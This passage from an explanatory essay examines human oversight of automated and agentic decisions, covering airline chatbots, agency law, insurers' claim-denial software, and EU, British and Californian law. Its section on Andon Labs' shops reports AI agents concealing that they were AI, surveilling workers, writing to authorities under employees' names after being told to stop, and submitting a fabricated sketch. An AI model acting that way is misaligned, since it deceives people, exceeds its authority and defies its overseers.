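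An Air Canada representative looked at the problem before it reached the tribunal. In February 2023, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, the representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The representative had all the information needed to settle the claim, but it is unclear from the decision whether they had the authority to. When a customer produces a written promise from the company's own software, the case should go straight to someone who can approve payment, and this trigger is easy to define.

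### What agency law adds

Agency law deals with people who act on behalf of others, such as employees who sign contracts for their company. Kolt draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law. A company is bound by a deal when its agent has actual authority to make it, which covers what the company has told the agent to do and anything necessary or incidental to that. It can also be bound by apparent authority, if its own conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe the agent may make the deal. A company that learns of an unauthorised deal and accepts it has ratified it, so an owner who finds one in a report should quickly decide whether to reject it.

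Under these rules, Claudius's job offer would probably not have bound anyone. Claudius had no actual authority to hire, and an Anthropic employee had little reason to believe that an experimental vending machine did. The result could be different if a company let its agent advertise a job, interview a stranger and make an offer. A secret limit on wages would then be a weak defence.

The Restatement currently treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. Kolt therefore uses agency law to think about AI agents and doesn't settle when one can legally bind a company. Legal scholars disagree about whether the Restatement's position should change. The difference may be small for a customer, because a company that uses software as its instrument is making the promise itself. The tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot in much the same way.

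Under agency law, a company is also liable for its own negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent, if the harm was foreseeable. Nobody could reasonably expect a snack shop to foresee a dispute over onion futures, but a company that lets an agent recruit staff can foresee questions about wages, and would struggle to explain why no person checked the offers.

Basing liability on control is risky because a company might escape blame by supervising its agent less. Kolt prefers to consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Liability would then usually fall on the companies that build and deploy the agent, since they, unlike the customer, can add a trigger for handing decisions to a human.

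### Andon Labs's later shops

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses that dealt with the public and gave their agents more authority than Claudius had. One was Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna was given $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers.

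Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. This is a sensible safeguard because it protects their wages even if nobody notices the agent's mistake. It doesn't cover hiring, where applicants may also have rights when software makes decisions about them. Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna didn't tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that disclosing this would hurt its chances of hiring them. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, adds that Luna monitored employees and, because of system errors, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

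Luna had a way to ask for help. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, says that the agent consults "the Board" about broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainties. Its examples don't include legal questions. Luna changed employees' schedules without asking, although employment law often covers working hours.

The other business was a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona arranged contracts and permits itself, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Fortune reports that the café passed a labour inspection. But in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a barista said that the agent messaged him at night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. Andon Labs said that it would have stepped in if the agent had set poor pay. Pay is easy to check because it is a single number in a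 contract. A forgotten holiday request is harder to notice, because somebody has to compare the agent's messages with the schedule, or the barista needs a person to complain to.

Mona's dealings with public authorities were more serious. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the city's alcohol licensing office under an employee's name and, after being told to stop, did so again under another employee's name. The agent apparently used the names to get an answer, but the employees could have been held responsible for statements they had never seen. Requiring a person to approve every message to a government address would have prevented both emails, and a café sends so few of these messages that reviewing them would take little work.

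Mona also applied to the police for a permit and attached a sketch of the street that it had made up, according to Andon Labs's account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). It applied through an online service that didn't require BankID, the electronic ID Swedes use to log in and sign documents. Where a service does require BankID, a person has to identify themselves before the application can go in, whether or not the agent has recognised a legal question. To catch a made-up sketch, that person still needs to look at it and know what the street looks like.

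## Health insurance: doctors signing denials prepared by software

Requiring a person to sign a decision doesn't make them look at what they are signing. American health insurers have this problem on a far larger scale than Andon Labs's café. Laws in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the largest insurers, doctors reportedly signed these refusals in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

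Cigna's PxDx software compared each claim with a list, and nH Predict, which UnitedHealth uses for patients leaving hospital, only makes a forecast, so neither is an AI agent. Both are still useful cases because software did the preliminary work for a decision that only a doctor had the authority to make.

### How an insurer refuses a claim

An insurer can review care before the patient receives it (prior authorisation), during a stay in a hospital or nursing facility, or afterwards, when the bill arrives. It may refuse to pay for an administrative reason, such as a wrong code, or because it considers the care medically unnecessary. Software can settle many administrative questions. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica reports that when the question is medical, a nurse typically screens the claim and then a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, reviews it.

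A refusal on medical grounds has legal consequences because it determines whether the insurer owes money under its contract. The patient then has to pay the bill, go without the care or appeal. The insurer may also break the law if it refuses without a proper review. California's regulations, for example, require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims.

Former Cigna executives said that processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars. If it costs $300 to review a $350 blood test, reviewing these tests saves money only if more than six in seven are unjustified. Cigna therefore used to pay many small claims without checking them.

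Cigna removed most of that cost with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Alan Muney and his team at the company listed the tests and treatments it would accept for each illness. Software flagged any claim that didn't match, and a medical director rejected the flagged claims without opening the patients' files.

Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after considering the change in 2014. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Proper reviews of those claims would have cost $300 each, or $5.3 million in total, so the plan made financial sense only if nobody did them.

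### 100 hours for 300,000 claims

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, the refusals took all the doctors together about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors for two months.

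Three doctors signed at least 264,000 of the refusals, and one of them signed 121,000. A former Cigna doctor described an even faster pace, saying it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a physician, and the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would normally require a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor's access to the file hadn't guaranteed a sensible decision.

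Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct codes, and it denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. That last point is fair, but the patient still gets a bill. ProPublica's account of whether doctors examined the claims is better supported, because Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims, and Cigna didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

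Muney defends the system, saying that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that checking each one by hand would add to the cost of medicine. A well-made list could be more consistent than hundreds of hurried doctors. But an insurer that relies on one should tell patients that software applied a rule. A doctor's signature gives the false impression that somebody considered their case, which may discourage them from appealing.

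The courts haven't yet decided whether PxDx was lawful. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over it proceed (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). The judge also ruled that three plaintiffs, including the woman the case is named after, lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Patients can easily think PxDx denied their treatment when it didn't, because a letter signed by a doctor doesn't show what the software did.

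The case continues with two other plaintiffs. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed in August, the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply on 29 October to represent a wider class of patients, with written arguments continuing until March 2027. The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027. Another proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### A predicted discharge date

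After a hospital stay, older patients often need weeks of daily nursing or therapy in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages this care for several Medicare Advantage insurers. These are private insurers that the government pays to cover people in Medicare, its health programme mainly for people 65 and over. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay.

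Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated the tool for the health news site STAT in 2023, in a series reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They describe Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. In 2019, nH Predict estimated a stay of 16.6 days for her, and on the 17th day her insurer, a naviHealth customer, stopped paying. Her medical notes showed that she couldn't dress, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars.

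nH Predict estimates how long similar patients stayed, but under Medicare's rule, coverage depends on whether this patient still needs daily skilled care. If the estimate is an accurate median, about half of patients will need care for longer than it predicts.

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020. Managers told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted number of days and later tightened this to 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). For a stay like Walter's, 1% is about four hours. The target was very tight even if managers applied it to an average across patients. For twenty patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, 1% of the 340-day total is 3.4 days. A case manager who got one patient an extra week would miss the target unless other patients left early.

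Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth had fired her for missing performance goals. Several others found the predictions helpful and objected only to how managers used them.

Case managers could recommend a longer stay, but a doctor made the final decision. In 2021, staff complained that one doctor kept overruling such recommendations. A supervisor told them that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager at naviHealth said the company was unaware of these complaints and trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

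### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that nH Predict helps care coordinators plan for a patient's return home and choose when to review whether the stay should continue, but doesn't decide coverage. It says the coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but not refuse it. If they can't establish that care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool.

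This division of authority is sensible because a denial can harm the patient and so needs a more qualified person, just as the answer that released Waymo's car past the school bus should have needed a second check. But the tool can influence denials even if no doctor looks at it. A coordinator whose job depends on the predicted date has a reason to refer the case to a doctor on that date instead of approving another week, so UnitedHealth's description and the former employees' complaints could both be accurate.

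Patients and their families sued in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern the company's contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth must also hand over records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. Those records may be the most revealing, because a policy of following Medicare's criteria has little effect if staff lose their jobs for following them. The order did not resolve whether nH Predict decided coverage.

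UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the central allegations and points out that the court hasn't certified a class. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for requesting certification and December 2027 as the trial-ready date. On 1 September she gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new dates for the later steps, so a trial may come later.

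### California's answer: a professional who considers the patient

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that care isn't necessary. That person must review and consider the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

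The law also restricts the software that insurers use in these reviews. The software may not base its result solely on data about a group of patients or replace the professional's decision, and state regulators can inspect it. Insurers can still use software to speed up approvals, which is how Cigna says it uses PxDx.

A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds can't have considered 50 medical histories, so the process that ProPublica described would break this rule. The use of a forecast like nH Predict's is harder to judge, because an insurer could use it alongside the patient's own record, and a regulator would have to find out which one had determined the decision. SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on productivity targets, so a doctor could open each file for a few seconds and claim to have considered it.

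The law also covers only insurers that California regulates, not employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves under federal law. It probably does little for Medicare Advantage patients, since the Minnesota judge found that Medicare law overrode most of the state-law claims in that case. Laws elsewhere define human involvement more broadly, to cover more than medical decisions.

### WISeR: paying the reviewer from the savings

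Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has required little prior authorisation. In January 2026, it began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the pilot, technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for some services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for arthritis.

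A doctor or hospital can request approval in advance, or provide the service and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. AI can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a service doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules. The provider can then correct the request and resubmit it as often as necessary.

This puts the handoff in the right place, because only refusals need a person. But the payment gives companies a reason to refuse. Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avoid, adjusted for its performance on quality measures. Suppose the share is 10% and a procedure costs $10,000. The company earns $1,000 if its clinician refuses the procedure and nothing if the clinician approves it. Even if one in five refusals is later reversed and earns nothing, an extra refusal is worth $800 on average, far more than an hour of the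 clinician's time costs.

The clinician may never receive any of that money, and the company could protect their independence by paying a fixed salary and setting no targets. But the company would still choose whom to hire, how many cases to assign and how cautiously to set the software. A flat fee for each completed review, with a penalty for each wrong refusal, would give the company less reason to refuse. Medicare would then also need to check approvals, because a company that lost money only on wrong refusals would have a reason to approve everything.

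Medicare can't judge the quality of the reviews from total savings, because wrong refusals also save money. It could check by sending a random sample of refusals and approvals to clinicians whose pay doesn't depend on what they decide.

### Signs of a real review

Review time is the easiest thing to measure. Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, so it had the information to spot the problem. An insurer could set a minimum time for each type of case and investigate any doctor who falls well below it. Like engineers who sign off code changes, doctors would also need a daily caseload cap.

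The reviewing doctor also needs the patient's record. Former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent for automatic refusal lacked even basic information such as race and gender. A good screen would show the treating doctor's reason for requesting the care next to the rule that the software applied, and link to the relevant notes. The insurer can log whether the reviewing doctor opened the notes. It should also require that doctor to write a sentence or two on why this patient doesn't qualify, which would have made it harder to refuse a vitamin D test on the grounds that the patient had never had one.

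A third sign is how often doctors disagree with the software. Suppose 5% of the refusals it proposes are wrong, and an attentive doctor notices half of those. That doctor would have less than a 1% chance of accepting 200 in a row. A doctor who never disagrees in 121,000 cases is almost certainly not reviewing them, unless the software is close to perfect. It isn't publicly known how often Cigna's doctors approved a claim that PxDx had flagged.

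The rate at which a doctor overrules the software can also mislead, because a doctor could meet a quota by overruling it at random. A better test is to plant cases with known answers, like the dangerous command in the Claude Code study. Here, the planted cases would be denials of claims that independent doctors have already agreed the insurer should pay.

None of this will work if the doctor or the staff who prepare the case lose money or status by approving care. Case managers at naviHealth had patients' records and often had time to read them, but a 1% target gave them a reason to ignore what they read. Insurers could judge reviewers on their accuracy in a random sample of cases, counting a wrong denial as at least as serious as a wrong approval.

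### What appeals leave out

Appeals seem to offer a simpler test, because someone has already checked the first decision. According to a July letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the refusals to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities that were appealed. The letter draws on federal inspectors' reports about requests from June 2024.

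But few patients appeal. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal, and an article in The Hospitalist on the nH Predict lawsuit puts the share of policyholders who appeal at 0.2%. Such low appeal rates make reversal rates hard to interpret, as an example with two hypothetical insurers shows.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 3,000 |
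| Appeals | 20 | 20 |
| Successful appeals | 18 | 18 |
| Reversal rate | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody corrects | 182 | 2,982 |

Insurer B makes 15 times as many mistakes, but both insurers have the same reversal rate on appeal. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate probably overstates how often denials are wrong. Some denials were also reasonable given the information available and were reversed only because the patient's doctor later sent more. But the sickest patients may be unable to appeal at all.

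Social media posts claim that UnitedHealth uses an AI with a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) traces this claim to the 2023 lawsuit. The figure in the complaint is the rate at which refusals were reversed when patients contested them, so it doesn't measure errors among all refusals, let alone errors by nH Predict.

The 99.7% figure is still alarming, because almost every patient who contested a refusal got the admission approved, but only after a delay that can harm someone recovering from a stroke or surgery. UnitedHealth says its doctors never relied on nH Predict when refusing admissions, and that coordinators stopped using it for those reviews in May 2023, a year before the inspectors' data. If so, people made these refusals without the tool, and removing it didn't make the reviews reliable.

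Refusal rates cover every request, so comparing them between insurers doesn't depend on who appeals. UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while 16 smaller insurers refused an average of 41%. Differences between their patients could explain some of the gap, and nH Predict can't explain it if UnitedHealth is right that naviHealth doesn't use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals. An inspector can still use the gap to decide which insurer's files to open first.

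If independent doctors reviewed 400 randomly chosen refusals, whether or not the patient had appealed, they could estimate the insurer's error rate to within about five percentage points. At $300 a case, the audit would cost $120,000, or 5% of what Cigna expected to save each year by refusing to pay for one type of nerve test.

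## Legal tests of human involvement in Europe, Britain and California

SB 1120 covers one kind of decision by one kind of professional, while privacy laws cover a much wider range, including decisions about credit, jobs and housing. A lawyer applying these laws usually asks first whether software made a decision about a person, then whether the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person, and finally whether somebody took a real part in making it. If software made a significant decision and nobody took a real part, the person affected has extra rights, and in the EU the decision may be unlawful.

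Suppose a company that rents out 10,000 homes uses an AI agent to screen applicants. The agent reads each applicant's form, payslips and credit report, emails former landlords, and recommends whether to accept. An employee sees the applicant's name, a score and the word "Reject", and clicks to confirm. At 200 rejections an hour, the employee spends 18 seconds on each. That is too short to read three payslips and a landlord's letter, though it is 15 times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim.

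### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

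The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has rejected one version of the argument that a company's software only advises and somebody else decides. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

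The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself a decision if the score played "a determining role" in whether a bank gave credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan when the score was low. The CJEU also wanted to avoid the gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

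So a bank employee's involvement doesn't take SCHUFA's score outside Article 22, and SCHUFA needs one of the article's exceptions. The German court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid one, since the relevant statute regulates how companies use scores, not how they calculate them.

If the letting company buys its scores from a screening firm and rejects nearly everyone with a low score, that firm is in SCHUFA's position. The judgment is harder to apply when the company runs its own agent, because the case involved three parties and here the company already holds everything an applicant might ask for. A court could treat the agent's recommendation as the decision, or it could ask whether the employee's click was real involvement, and the company would probably lose either way.

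Under draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, making a decision involves evaluating personal information, and software that only applies a rule a person has already set isn't making one. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which covers automated decision-making (ADM), gives the example of a lettings platform that makes decisions by judging people on their rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour, whereas a shop's system that accepts only certain payment cards does not make decisions.

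This could shorten the employee's queue. Suppose 120 of the 200 rejections an hour happen because somebody else has already taken the home. Software can send those, since they need no judgement about the applicant. The employee would then have 80 an hour left to judge.

A rule that rejects anyone who earns less than 30 times the monthly rent is harder to classify. The ICO's draft might treat it as a rule that a person set. But the CJEU reads "decision" broadly, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of one. A company in the EU therefore can't safely assume that a simple rule is exempt.

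### Effects that count

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's legal status or rights, as when an authority refuses a visa or a benefit. Rejecting a rental application leaves the applicant's legal rights unchanged, so it more naturally falls under "similarly significant" effects. The ICO lists access to housing as a factor to consider, along with jobs, health, education and credit. A video service's recommendations usually have neither kind of effect.

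A rejection may hurt someone whose lease ends on Friday far more than someone with two other offers, and the agent may not have the information to tell them apart. The ICO advises companies to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently separate the two groups. The company's size also matters, because an agent that misreads the payslips of people with two part-time jobs could reject the same person for every suitable home among the 10,000.

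### What counts as taking part

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the EU's official guidelines on Article 22, under which a company can't escape the rule by "fabricating human involvement". Whoever oversees the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* sets a similar test. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can add detail by regulation, but for now it comes from the ICO's draft, which lists five things to expect of the person involved.

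| What the ICO expects | The employee who confirms 200 rejections an hour |
| --- | --- |
| Reviews the decision when the review can still affect the result | Yes, if the click comes before the rejection letter |
| Can influence the result | Yes, if the screen also has an "Accept" button |
| Has the discretion and authority to change it | Doubtful, if a manager questions every acceptance |
| Has the training to understand the system's logic and limits | Possibly, after a course |
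| Takes into account the data behind the decision | No, because the screen shows only a name and a score |

The employee fails on the last point regardless of the others. More time alone wouldn't help, because there is nothing on the screen to consider. If reading an application properly takes four minutes, the 80 rejections that need judgement each hour would take more than five hours to review, so the company would need six people instead of one.

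The ICO expects the person to meet these criteria for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. Checking a sample is a good way to discover that the agent misreads payslips, but the decisions about applicants outside the sample still have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either.

The ICO has examined a very similar situation in recruitment, where most employers it spoke to believed that their screening tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose whom to advance. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager reads the applications that the software marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and had been trained to review every score. So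 even if the letting company carefully reads the applications it accepts, that wouldn't count as human involvement in its rejections.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services than the ordinary British test, which depends on what the person actually does. Under the weaker test, processing is entirely automated only if it gives a person no opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". An "Accept" button that the employee never presses would probably satisfy that test.

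It also matters when the person comes in. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the theory of computation to distinguish software that asks a person a single question after doing all the work from software that can consult the person repeatedly and continue from each answer. The letting company's employee gets only the final question. If a former landlord never replied and the agent counted that against the applicant, the employee can't tell from the score. A question halfway through ("The landlord hasn't replied. Should I wait?") would take seconds to answer and could change the result. The paper also finds an unavoidable trade-off between responsibility and explainability. An employee who answers several questions has more real influence, but it is harder to work out afterwards how much of the result came from the employee.

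### What a company must do if the review doesn't count

The European, British and Californian tests are similar, but failing them has different consequences.

| | EU | Britain | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A significant decision without real human involvement | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Generally lawful with safeguards | Lawful with notice and, in most cases, an opt-out or a human appeal |
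| Date | In force since May 2018 | In force since 5 February 2026 | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, the letting company would have to rely on one of Article 22's exceptions. It could argue that automation is necessary to enter into a tenancy, but that is hard to show when other landlords manage without it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing companies to use this exception even where a person could have made the decision. Consent is also a weak basis, because an applicant who must agree or lose the home hasn't agreed freely. Under either exception, the applicant can still demand human intervention, give their own account and contest the decision.

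Britain used to have the same rule. The 2025 Act replaces "a prohibition with exceptions" with "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the ICO, as quoted by the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions don't apply to decisions made before February 2026. A company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The ICO lets employers either review every candidate properly or automate openly with these safeguards.

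Automating openly would be cheaper for the letting company. Over a seven-hour day, the agent makes 560 rejections that need judgement. If 5% of those applicants object, the share Cigna expected to appeal, and each objection takes 20 minutes, two people can handle them, while reviewing all 560 would take six. But most wrongly rejected applicants would never object, and those who did might win only after the company had let the flat to someone else. A serious safeguard would keep the home available for a few days or offer the applicant the next similar one.

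British law is also stricter about sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or ethnic origin. A significant decision based even partly on such data can't be solely automated without explicit consent or specific legal grounds. This is a particular problem for agents, because they read whatever people send, while a form with fixed boxes can leave such facts out. A bank statement may show disability benefits, and a landlord's email may mention an illness. Without consent or those legal grounds, the company would have to remove such details first or have a person make the decision.

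The ICO consulted on its draft guidance until the end of May 2026. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, so its details could still change.

### California's version

California's rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) and apply to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. They cover "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning software that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For software to fall outside this definition, according to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, a human reviewer must know how to use and interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The law firm Manatt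 adds, in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, that the reviewer must analyse the output and base any change on that analysis.

The "other relevant information" would be decisive for the letting company. Suppose it adds a paragraph of reasons to the screen beside the agent's score. An employee who reads only that paragraph has reviewed only the agent's output. The screen would also have to show the payslips or the landlord's letter, and the employee would have to look at them.

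California's rules cover housing decisions, except those based solely on whether a home is vacant and whether the payment went through. The 120 rejections for homes already taken are therefore outside the rules, as they probably are in Britain. For the other rejections, the company must notify applicants before using the agent. It must also let them opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Applicants can ask how the agent reached its result.

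The agency's earlier draft also covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which could have included an agent whose recommendation an employee considers carefully. After businesses and others commented, the agency dropped insurance and criminal justice from the list of significant decisions and narrowed the definition to software used without human involvement. Adding a reviewer therefore now removes all of these duties, which gives companies more reason to claim that they have one.

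### What the AI Act asks of designers and overseers

Article 22 and its British and Californian counterparts apply when human involvement is missing. The EU's AI Act instead requires companies to make human oversight possible for "high-risk" systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and evaluating people's creditworthiness. The list doesn't mention private tenancies, but the letting company's agent estimates whether applicants can pay, which looks a lot like evaluating creditworthiness. The Act's preamble also gives access to housing as one reason for treating credit scoring as high-risk. The company should therefore assume its agent is probably covered.

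Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the designer to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the risk, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. A screen showing only a name, a score and the word "Reject" would be hard to defend under it, because nobody can interpret a score without knowing what went into it.

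Another article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The designer would therefore be mainly responsible for the bad screen, and the letting company for the 18-second pace. Dividing responsibility this way makes it harder for either to blame the employee, who would otherwise be in what Elish called a moral crumple zone.

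Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the identification of people at a distance by features such as their faces. If a camera in a lobby matches a visitor to a list of banned people, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The rule doesn't cover checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as comparing an applicant's selfie with their passport.

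These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment. The trade association Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime, so the delay doesn't make the letting company's current process lawful.

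### Change of purpose as a legal event

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. An agent that strays from its task can therefore break the law even if each step it takes looks normal. The company must also be able to show that it complied.

When a company wants to reuse data without consent or a law that permits it, Article 6(4) lists factors to weigh. They include how closely the old and new purposes are linked, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect the people concerned, and whether there are safeguards such as encryption.

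Suppose the letting company's agent finds that rejected applicants' payslips show how much people in each district could afford, and proposes using them to set next year's rents. The link to the original purpose is weak. The applicants sent their payslips because they needed a home, and they wouldn't expect them to be used to help raise rents. Income is sensitive in the ordinary sense, though it isn't special category data under the GDPR. The applicants may also pay more as a result. Under this test, the reuse is probably incompatible. If the agent calculated one average income for each district and deleted the names, the answer would be less clear, but the company would still need to assess the reuse before the agent started.

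Even if the reuse is compatible, the company must tell people about the new purpose beforehand. Whoever is responsible for those notices needs to know about the change before it happens, so they are the natural owner of the trigger for a change of purpose. The agent's request should state what the company told people when it collected the data, because a manager can't judge compatibility without knowing the original purpose.

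The AI Act puts its heaviest duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment before release, on the "provider", normally the company that developed the system. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk legally becomes its provider and takes on those duties.

With agents, that can happen easily. Suppose the letting company buys a general assistant to arrange viewings and answer questions about parking. In a busy week, a manager types, "Also rank the applicants by how likely they are to pay the rent." Nobody has changed any code, but the system is now arguably evaluating creditworthiness. Once the high-risk rules apply, that instruction may make the company a provider. A list of consequential actions would miss this, just as it would miss the linen supplier's customer ranking. Software could check new instructions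 for phrases such as "rank applicants" or "score employees" and send any match to whoever is responsible for legal compliance.

### Singapore's checkpoints

None of these laws specifies where in a long task an agent should stop. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, addressed this in January 2026 with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The guidance is voluntary, but companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

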